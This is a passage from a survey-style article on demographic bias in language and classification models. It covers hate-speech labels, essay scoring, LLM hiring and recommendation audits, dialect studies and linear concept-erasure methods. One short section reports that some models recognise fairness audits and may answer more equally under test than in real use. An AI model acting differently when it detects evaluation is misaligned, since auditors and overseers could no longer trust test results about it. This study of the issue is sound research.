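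Other datasets have the same problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to flag African-American English as abusive more often than Standard American English. The labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later work by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

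Newer models still have trouble with language whose meaning depends on the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested them on reclaimed slurs, which are insults from outsiders but which members of the group use among themselves. The models agreed with human judgement at a rate close to chance, and often below it. Models built for moderation were not consistently better than general-purpose ones.

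### First language and essay scores

In essay scoring, bias can be hard to separate from relevant differences. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on human scores for 480 essays. The test set contained 12,100 English exam essays by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band.

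Within every band that human raters assigned, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages on a five-point scale. It moved 52% of the low-band essays by European-language speakers to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers. The mix of languages in the training essays didn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of these essays, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

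As Gayed points out, different groups' essays in the same band may differ in quality. The high band includes scores from 4 to 5, so one group's essays could mostly deserve a 5 and another's a 4. Gayed's figures offer some support for this, since the languages with a larger share of essays placed in the high band by human raters were generally also those the model scored more generously within bands (a rank correlation of about 0.96 across 11 languages). Even a perfect scorer might produce this pattern, because a group with more essays in the high band probably also has more near the top of each band.

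But a biased scorer could produce it too. When an essay's quality is hard to determine, a model can reduce its average error by detecting signs of the writer's first language and moving the score towards that group's average. Unusually good writers from a group with low average scores would then lose marks because of how others in the group scored. The original scores within each band could help to separate the explanations, but the public data don't include them.

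In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) report that, among essays human raters scored above 0.8 out of 1, their model underrated second-language writers by 0.103 more than native speakers. Training the model to give similar representations to essays with similar scores from the two groups reduced the gap to 0.062 and improved agreement with the human raters.

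However, many of the second-language essays came from a separate collection that contained no essays by native speakers. Fan and Yun converted both collections' scores to the same scale, but a score of 0.8 may not represent the same quality in each, so the gap could partly reflect different marking standards.

Giving a scoring model information about which groups a student belongs to doesn't necessarily help. Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, added details such as gender, ethnicity and economic disadvantage to the text of each essay given to a small encoder. Agreement with human scores fell from 0.727 to 0.656, where 1 is perfect. The number of comparisons in which the model's errors differed significantly between groups rose from 4 to 7 out of 19. An ideal model could ignore unhelpful details, so the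 result is stronger evidence against this way of adding them than against the usefulness of the information. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, supplying the group as an input made the gaps smaller.

### Accurate labels and unequal errors

A classifier can treat groups differently even if its labels are accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 397,340 online biographies and took each person's occupation from the first sentence, so the labels were stated facts rather than someone's judgements. In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women, which makes the word "she" evidence that a biography is not about a surgeon.

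Suppose the rest of a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and half of physicians are women. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is a surgeon is 63% if the biography uses "he" and 23% if it uses "she". A classifier that chooses the more probable occupation will call the man a surgeon and the woman a physician. This minimises the total number of errors, but it misclassifies female surgeons more often than male surgeons.

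Across the 28 occupations, the gap between how often the word-count classifier recognised women and how often it recognised men had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles lowered the correlation only to 0.74. Two classifiers based on word embeddings gave similar results.

Such a classifier can make an occupation more unequal if recruiters use it to find candidates. Women made up 14.6% of surgeons in the data but only 11.6% of those the word-count classifier found, because it missed a larger share of female surgeons than of male ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the people recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

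Removing gender words from training text may not stop a classifier from responding to them later. In one study, researchers trained a neural network on biographies without pronouns and then tested it on biographies that included them. It gave more attention to "she" than a network that had seen the word in training. The researchers attributed this to the word embeddings, which already contained information about "she" from other text.

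Two recent medical studies also found large differences between groups. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compares four models on the same American hospital records. Three had gaps of more than 30 points against Asian patients on two measures of disparity, while the fourth had gaps of 10 and 3 points. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect the size of the gaps.

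Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, trained a network on 3.5 million pathology reports and then froze it. They used its 400-number representations to train one classifier to predict the site of a cancer and another to predict the patient's race. Twelve of the 400 numbers were among the 50 most important for both classifiers. Removing those 12 lowered the site classifier's accuracy by 0.07%, and the researchers conclude that demographic bias did not significantly influence its results.

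That conclusion is too strong. The share of cancers that the site classifier recognised still differed between racial groups by about 52 percentage points on average, and removing the shared numbers changed the gaps by less than one point. Shivanna and colleagues themselves suggest that information about race is spread across many of the 400 numbers. If so, removing a few of them would be a poor test of whether the classifier uses that information. Chance may also account for much of the gap. The smallest racial category had only about 1,100 test reports for 70 cancer sites, an average of 16 per site, so for rarer cancers one report could change the recognition rate considerably.

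## Decisions made by prompting a language model

An employer without records of past decisions can still screen applicants by pasting each résumé into the prompt of a general-purpose language model, describing the job and asking for a score. The model wasn't trained on that employer's hiring history, so a disparity in its scores must have another source. It could come from the text the model first learned from, or from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

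A disparity can arise in two ways. The model might infer which group an applicant belongs to and respond to that. Or it might prefer certain content whoever wrote it, and one group might produce that content more often. Suppose a model scores a text by

score = u × n + v × q

where n is 1 if the text has a feature the model favours and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the model's estimate of the probability that the author belongs to group A. The gap between the average scores of groups A and B is then

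gap = u × (share of A's texts with the feature − share of B's) + v × (average q for A − average q for B)

If v is 0, the model ignores the author's group, but the groups' scores still differ whenever the feature is more common in one group's texts. Preventing the model from inferring the group would remove only the second term. The two terms are harder to separate in real models, because a feature such as the topic of a text is also evidence about its author.

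### Content preferences in recommended posts

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of content preferences. Language models chose what to recommend from 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 members of a survey panel. The members had reported nine of their own attributes, including gender, age, race, ideology and income, so these labels didn't depend on the words of the posts.

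In each of Pagan and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose ten posts from 100 written at about the same time. The researchers tried six instructions, such as to pick the most informative posts or those most likely to cause debate, and five levels of information about each post. They ran 100 trials of each of the 90 combinations of model, instruction and information level. They measured skew as a group's share of the chosen posts minus its share of the posts the model did not choose.

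The models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts when they were given only the text. They most strongly favoured posts about news and social issues. When the models were told only to rank the posts, the share about these subjects was 27.6 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the others.

That preference alone would favour older authors. News and social issues account for 34.7% of all the posts, so a difference of 27.6 points means that the models recommended about 17% of posts on these subjects and 6% of the rest. Only 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 concern news or social issues, compared with 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over. If nothing but topic mattered, the models would recommend

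- 18 to 24: 15.3% × 17% + 84.7% × 6% ≈ 8% of posts
- 65 and over: 48.7% × 17% + 51.3% × 6% ≈ 11% of posts

Authors aged 65 and over gained an average of 3.5 points, while those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. Authors on the left gained 3.8 points and those on the right 2.6, and most of the offsetting losses were among centrists. Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points with each of the three models, a large loss for a group that makes up 8.6% of the authors. Claude and Gemini favoured men's posts, and GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's.

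The instruction greatly changed how much the models favoured men. Averaged over the models, men had almost no advantage when the task was to find popular or engaging posts, but an advantage of 11.5 points when it was to find posts that would cause debate. GPT-4o Mini went from favouring women by about seven points to favouring men by about as much.

Pagan and colleagues tested how much of the skew could be explained by the posts' content. They predicted the models' choices from the demographics of each post's author, first alone and then together with the post's topic, length, sentiment and style. Before they added the content features, 78 of the demographic associations were statistically significant. Adding them shrank the median association by 32.8%. Twenty-five associations lost significance and three changed direction. For example, men's posts had about 10% higher odds of being selected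 by Claude before the content features were added, and about 4% higher odds afterward.

Most of the skew therefore remained, but the models may still not have been responding to the authors' identities. The topic labels are coarse enough to put a post about pensions and a post about a student protest in the same category, and a preference for one over the other could also favour an age group. The part of the skew that disappeared is ambiguous too. Holding the topic constant would shrink the age effect whether a model responded only to topics or inferred authors' ages from them and favoured older people. Pagan and colleagues present the analysis as descriptive, not causal.

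They also gave the models likes, retweets and follower counts, which generally widened the gaps. Adding the authors' demographics to this information changed little. That is weak evidence that the models don't respond to identity, because they never received the demographics without the engagement figures. A model may also have already inferred an author's age or politics from the text, in which case stating them would add little.

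In a separate test, the models were asked to guess each author's attributes from one post. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, no better than always answering "White". GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to guess for most posts. Claude guessed gender correctly 69% of the time, somewhat better than the 54% base rate.

When one group is large, overall accuracy can understate how much information a model's guesses contain, as the result for race shows. Claude labelled 17% of Black authors as Black. It correctly labelled 96% of White authors, so it can have labelled at most 4% of them as Black. A Black author was therefore at least four times as likely as a White author to be labelled Black, even though the guesses were no more accurate overall than guesses made without the posts. Pagan and colleagues also point out that a model may use information it doesn't output when prompted for it.

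### Judging people by their dialect

Researchers can test whether identity affects a judgement by changing a cue to identity and keeping the content the same. In the *matched-guise* method, which sociolinguists developed in the 1960s, listeners rate recordings of a speaker saying the same thing in different accents, often without realising it is the same person. To apply the method to language models, researchers write the same message in two dialects and ask the model to judge the writer of each.

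In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues used this approach to compare how the models of the time responded to African-American English and Standard American English. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African-American English, and instructions to be fair hid the bias without removing it.

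Comparing those two dialects does not show whether the models responded to race or to prestige. African-American English suggests that the writer is Black, but many people also regard it as less prestigious than the standard variety. A model might judge writers of any low-prestige dialect less favorably, whatever their race.

Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed an experiment to separate these explanations, which Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes. They added two varieties from Nigeria, so that race and prestige no longer go together:

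| | Higher prestige | Lower prestige |
|---|---|---|
| American | Standard American English | African-American English |
| Nigerian | Nigerian Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin |

Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black writer. A model that responds only to race should rate them alike and rate Standard American English differently. A model that responds only to prestige should rate the two standard varieties differently from the other two. Nationality complicates the comparison, because a model might also respond differently to Nigerians than to Black Americans.

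Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They gave the sentences to ten open models in three settings of increasing closeness, in which the writer was a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each sentence, they measured how strongly the model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". Across more than half a million scores, the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes. This finding fits either explanation, but comparing the two Nigerian varieties is more informative because they differ in prestige while the race of their speakers is the same.

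Orji argues that because the sentences mean the same thing, any difference in a model's response must come from the dialect. That is right, but a model can respond to dialect without inferring the writer's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* gives a clear example. When researchers asked the open model OLMo-2 to guess users' race, writing in African-American English never led it to label someone Black. But changing the dialect affected its advice more than it affected the advice of the other two models in the study. The rate or amount OLMo-2 gave was 8% higher for African-American English in one task and 8% lower in another.

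OLMo-2 may simply respond differently to unfamiliar grammar, which would be a preference about content in the broad sense. Its answers about race show that a disparity between dialects isn't enough to establish that a model is reacting to the writer's group, though they don't prove that OLMo-2 had no internal representation of race.

### Résumés that models write and then score

Research on hiring provides evidence for both pathways. *Automating Inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) examines what happens when an applicant uses a language model to write a résumé and an employer uses one to score it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and assigned the applicant's gender at random. That comes to 60 résumés for each model and occupation.

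A classifier still identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés after the researchers removed direct references to gender. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

The German résumés in the study by Leininger and colleagues revealed gender about as clearly, but the models showed no broad gender difference in how often they used words linked with assertiveness or warmth. A résumé's wording can therefore reveal gender without following the usual stereotypes. The models may have shown no broad difference because they worked from job-seekers' profiles. In the PNAS study, the differences in content also became smaller when the models received details of the applicant's education and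 experience.

When the models scored the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the gap varied by occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by a similar amount in those where women hold more than 80%. In a simulation of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

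A small gap in scores can have this effect if many applicants score close to the cut-off. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, half the men pass, and women score about an eighth of a standard deviation lower on average, then 45% of women would pass.

The researchers also changed the stated gender while leaving the résumé the same, and the scores changed. The scores also depended on the different wording that the models had used for men and women. A woman could therefore receive a lower score both because a model had written her résumé in less favourable terms and because her gender was stated.

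Asking the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which collects comments from outside experts. One of these experts, Carlos Carrasco Farré, notes that a model can appear fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, and suggests this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

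The models also recommended monthly salaries 1.6% lower for women than for men on average, or about $79 less on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference could reach about $186. When the prompt indicated gender by a name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more for them.

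In May 2024, Elass et al. registered the experiment they report in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). Registration guards against choosing the main outcomes after seeing the results. It can't have fixed which models they would test, because developers hadn't yet released those models.

### Separating names from descriptions

Keita and colleagues studied the same question using 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection. They completed each résumé in twelve ways, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic or racial groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, and only the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording changed. The same candidate might appear once as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and once as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one.

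Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, assessed every résumé in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. They estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short assessment. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This held within each of the six groups. Differences between the groups were less consistent across models.

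The headline figures combine the effect of a male name, title and pronouns with the effect of descriptive wording usually associated with men. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns between the two versions of 300 résumés. For the ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models tested, but for the senior expert they did so in only one. The wording usually associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap.

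The experiment therefore found both a response to the applicant's gender and a preference for certain wording. It can't show how large each effect would be on real résumés, because the researchers chose stereotyped descriptions and gave them only to the matching gender. In practice, some women describe themselves as decisive and some men as empathetic, so wording would contribute less than it did in the experiment.

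The models' written assessments described women as warmer than men, but this difference shrank sharply when Keita and colleagues removed the words they had themselves put in the résumés.

A model that estimates lower salaries for women may also be accurately predicting earnings in a labour market that pays women less. The PNAS study found larger gaps in estimates for occupations with unequal pay, which fits this explanation. But an applicant who takes the estimate as advice may ask for less, so an accurate prediction can help maintain the pay gap.

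### Recommendations about real applicants

The résumé experiments hold qualifications fixed, but they don't show what happens to real applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, published in May 2026, reports on 3.4 million people who submitted about four million applications to 150 employers. The employers all used a tool from the same vendor, whose machine-learning models labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The tool may work quite differently from a prompted language model.

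The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule", which American regulators use to identify possible discrimination. The rule flags a job if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. By this measure, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job for which the tool disadvantaged their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 40,000 of their applications would have advanced.

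The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 75% |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 94% |

The two jobs pass the test when combined, even though each fails it alone, because their gaps cancel out. The same kind of cancellation hid the gender gaps in the PNAS study, so an audit of a hiring tool should examine each job separately.

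Stanford HAI describes the flagged disparities as discrimination by the tool, but the four-fifths rule compares only the rates at which the tool recommends each group. The figures don't show whether the tool inferred race, relied on a proxy or identified relevant differences. The résumé experiments do isolate the effect of a cue, but they use artificial applications.

### Why different studies find different groups favoured

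Studies of language models in hiring disagree about which group has the advantage. Most adapt the *correspondence audit*, a method from labour economics in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In the best-known example, from 2004, applications with typically White names received 50% more replies than those with typically Black names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) repeats this test with 14 language models and about 24,000 pairs of applications for each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women's names.

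Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect post-training is responsible, because developers use it partly to correct biases and may overcorrect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), a study of 29 models and 177 occupations, also links the influence of these attributes on hiring decisions to the training meant to make models behave well.

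*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* isn't strong evidence of a general trend, because only one of its 14 models dates from before 2024. Post-training is a plausible explanation for the change since 2023, but newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in size and in the text they were trained on. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would better isolate its effect.

Differences between the models can't fully explain the varied results, because the same model can favour different groups in different tests. The PNAS study shows that the choice of occupations affects the result: a study that used mostly engineering jobs would tend to find a bias against women, and one that used mostly nursing jobs would tend to find a bias against men. The type of decision also affects the result. In the PNAS study, women's average suitability scores were about equal to men's, but their recommended salaries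 were lower.

The studies also differ in the kind of system they tested. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which some systems discriminated by race and gender, most strongly against Black men. According to Keita and colleagues, the underlying study used models that convert text to embeddings and retrieve résumés without being instructed to act as a recruiter.

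Context in the prompt also affects decisions. As Keita and colleagues note, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic details to the prompt.

The form of the question can affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares rating applications with ranking them, and finds that the audit's format had about as large an effect as the applicants' demographics. No model showed a difference between Black and White names in hiring that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no such difference in any of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage.

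This correction is necessary because some comparisons will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 comparisons would produce about two false positives on average, even if the models treated everyone alike. A researcher who reported only those two could easily find opposite biases in two similar models.

Models may also recognise a test, and might then give more equal answers than they would give a real employer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* checked for recognition with a forced-choice question. All three models identified every application as a fairness test when the format was openly comparative. Disguising the format lowered the rate to 48% for Claude Sonnet 5 but left it at 100% for Gemini. The forced choice may exaggerate how often the models would notice a test unprompted.

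### Different cues for the same group

Most hiring audits use only names to indicate race or gender. This approach relies on the assumption that if a model treats two names differently, the same difference will appear when a dialect or a direct statement indicates the group. *Different Demographic Cues* tests this assumption with 14.8 million prompts in which users ask whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request or whether an employer has broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

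The prompts indicated race in one of four ways: a direct statement, a first name for the user, a question rewritten in African-American English, or an earlier conversation with a person of that race placed before the question. They indicated gender in the same ways, except for dialect. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, the researchers measured how much a cue changed the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then compared cues by correlating these changes across questions, where a correlation of 1 means an identical pattern. Different lists of Black names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99, even though few names appeared on more than one list. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and direct statements, but only about 0.49 between African-American English and the other cues.

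The type of cue mattered more than the race it was meant to indicate. The effects of Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while the effects of different cues to the same race correlated at about 0.66. Adding a name to a prompt may change a model's answer mainly because the prompt now contains a name, whatever race it suggests.

These inconsistencies can reverse the conclusion of an audit. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users appeared to get better results than White users with one cue and worse results with another, and the difference between the two cues was statistically significant. The same was true of gender in eight of nine combinations. An audit using only one cue would get the direction wrong, as judged by the majority of cues, 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

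Those figures overstate the practical difference in some cases. The study used hundreds of thousands of prompts for most cues, so even a very small difference between cues can be statistically significant, and the gaps for names and earlier conversations were usually close to zero. The direction shown by most cues may also be wrong. If most cues barely reveal race to a model, they may agree because none of them tests its response to race well.

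The researchers checked this by prompting the models to classify each user as "Black", "White" or "Unknown". The table shows how often two of the models output "Black" when the cue was meant to indicate a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African-American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
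| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A model that gives equal answers for Black and White names may not have connected the names with race, or may have connected them too weakly to name a race. Equal answers therefore don't show how the model would treat someone it had identified as Black. Stating a person's demographic group directly avoids this problem, but it may make the model more cautious than it would be in an ordinary conversation. For example, GPT-5's career advice varied with a user's favourite sport, but the model declined to base advice on a stated gender.

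The other cues carry information besides race. The questions rewritten in African-American English had a lower reading level than the originals, and the earlier conversations made the prompts longer and introduced new topics. Reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations, even after the researchers controlled for the race the cue was meant to indicate and the race the model guessed. A difference in answers between two cues can therefore come from the cues' style.

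Names have this problem too, because they can also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship. The researchers recommend using several cues that real users would give and reporting the result for each one separately. An average across the cues would depend on the mix a study used, and could be close to zero for a model that treats people worse when they write in one dialect and better when they state their race.

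## Erasing demographic information from representations

An employer can't remove every cue to gender from a résumé, and telling a model to ignore gender doesn't always work. A third option is linear erasure, which edits the model's representation of the résumé instead of the text, so that no linear classifier can recover gender from it. Unlike adversarial training, linear erasure works on an encoder that has already been trained.

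### Deleting one direction

The simplest edit removes a single direction, using the same formula as before, h′ = h − (w·h)w. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to word embeddings in 2016. They computed a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then set the component of every gender-neutral word along that direction to zero. A further adjustment made words such as "nurse" equally close to both words in each pair.

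Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the information about gender survived the edit. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering algorithm divided the edited words into two groups that matched their original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

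The edit changes how close a word is to "he" and "she", but hardly changes how close it is to other words. "Nurse" stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "she" before the edit. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour one cluster of words over the other. Their experiments concern stereotypes about words, not the gender of individuals, but a probe can also use more than one direction to predict an individual's gender.

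### Deleting directions until probes fail

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, the method behind amnesic probing. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute being erased, then deletes the direction that the classifier relies on from every representation. This moves the representations into the classifier's nullspace, the set of representations to which its weights give a score of zero. The method repeats these steps with new linear classifiers until they can no longer predict the attribute.

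For an attribute with two values, each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the whole series amounts to one multiplication:

h′ = Ph, where P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

Here I is the matrix that leaves h unchanged, and w₁ to wₙ are the deleted directions, each of length 1. Multiplying h by each term wwᵀ gives the part of h that lies along w.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word embeddings. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%.

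They then tested how erasure affects a classifier that predicts people's occupations from De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies. With BERT's representations, erasure reduced the average gap in the rate of correct predictions between men and women in the same occupation from 18.4 percentage points to 9.5. (This average gives large gaps extra weight.) Overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Erasure lowered accuracy much more when race and the task were strongly correlated. On the race-labelled tweets, erasure reduced the gap between dialects from 19 points to 16 in balanced data and lowered accuracy by only one point. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the gap fell from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable, since race helps to predict sentiment in such data.

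### Equal averages

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted only the direction that joins the two groups' average representations. This single deletion was about as effective as 35 rounds of nullspace projection at preventing linear classifiers from recovering gender from word embeddings, and it disturbed the other relationships between words less.

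*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes fail exactly when every group has the same average representation, which is why one deletion is enough. A linear probe gives a representation h the score b + w·h, so its average score for a group is b + w·μ, where μ is the group's average representation. Groups with equal average representations therefore get equal average scores, whatever the weights w are.

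The usual losses, including −ln p, are convex, so by Jensen's inequality a group's average loss is never lower than the loss from giving everyone in the group its average score. If the groups' average scores are equal, giving everyone that score does at least as well as the probe, so the probe does no better than a prediction based only on the groups' sizes. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear probe achieves a lower loss than any constant score.

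Many edits make the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues derive the one that changes the representations least, as measured by average squared distance, and call it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. For two groups their formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is now the average over everyone, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. The fraction estimates how far h lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that much of δ. Two points that differ by δ, such as the groups' averages, end up in the same place.

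LEACE uses the covariances to keep information that plain deletion would lose. Suppose the first number in a representation is 1 for experienced applicants and −1 for others. The second number is the first plus 1 for men and the first minus 1 for women. Experience is equally common among men and women, so their averages differ only in the second number, and plain deletion sets that number to zero for everyone. LEACE uses the first number to work out how much of the second is due to experience and removes only the rest, which leaves the two numbers equal. The average squared change is 2 for plain deletion and 1 for LEACE.

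### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose half of group A is at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in group B is at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns a weight of zero and gives everyone the same probability of belonging to A. But distance from zero identifies each person's group perfectly. Something similar happened with Ravfogel and colleagues' word embeddings. A small neural network still recovered the words' gender leanings 85.0% of the time after the linear classifier's accuracy had dropped to chance.

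Even a linear rule can separate these groups if somebody chooses the cut-off. A screener that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. If the groups are equally large, the same rule used as a probe identifies the group correctly 75% of the time. The theorem covers losses and average scores, so it doesn't rule out a 50-percentage-point gap in yes-or-no decisions. Belrose and colleagues prove that every linear classifier satisfies "statistical parity" after erasure, but they define this as equal average scores, which is weaker than the equal acceptance rates that demographic parity requires.

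*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a linear classifier with more than two labels can leak an attribute through its predictions even if linear probes can't recover that attribute from its input. With two labels, the leakage is bounded.

Preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute would be much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can do it without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in something like encrypted form.

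### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which is that the direction a probe finds may not be the attribute's own direction. Suppose a representation has two numbers, q for qualifications and g for gender, with g equal to 1 for men and −1 for women. A screener accepts everyone whose q is above zero and ignores g. If the qualified people in the data are mostly men, a gender probe may give some weight to qualifications too, for example w = (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction changes the first number to

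q′ = q − 0.6 × (0.6q + 0.8g) = 0.64q − 0.48g

The edit makes a screener that had ignored gender depend on it. For example, if a man and a woman both have q = 0.5, the man's value after the edit is −0.16 and the woman's is 0.80, so the screener rejects him and accepts her.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may still use qualifications here, even though g alone identifies everyone's gender. Training tends to produce the probe with the widest margin between the groups, and a correlated feature can widen that margin even when it adds no accuracy.

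Researchers tested nullspace projection on classifiers trained on data in which the attribute never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. The classifiers were then frozen, and a safe method would not have changed their decisions. On tweets, with race or gender as the attribute, accuracy eventually fell below 60% as the projection continued, whenever the attribute was correlated with the task. Stopping earlier could be worse, because it could make a classifier start using the attribute. In an artificial task, a classifier that had ignored sentence length began to shift its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points when the length changed.

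This is probably a harsh test because the frozen classifier can't adapt to the erasure, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer afterward. But the result also weakens amnesic probing as evidence of causal use. If erasure lowers accuracy for a classifier that never used the attribute, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier used it.

LEACE doesn't use a trained probe, but it has a related problem, because the difference between the groups' averages includes any difference in their qualifications. In the earlier example, 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people of either gender. Men then average 0.6 and women 0.4, but linear erasure requires the averages to be equal. Adding 0.2 to every woman's score would make them equal, but equally qualified men and women would then get different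 scores.

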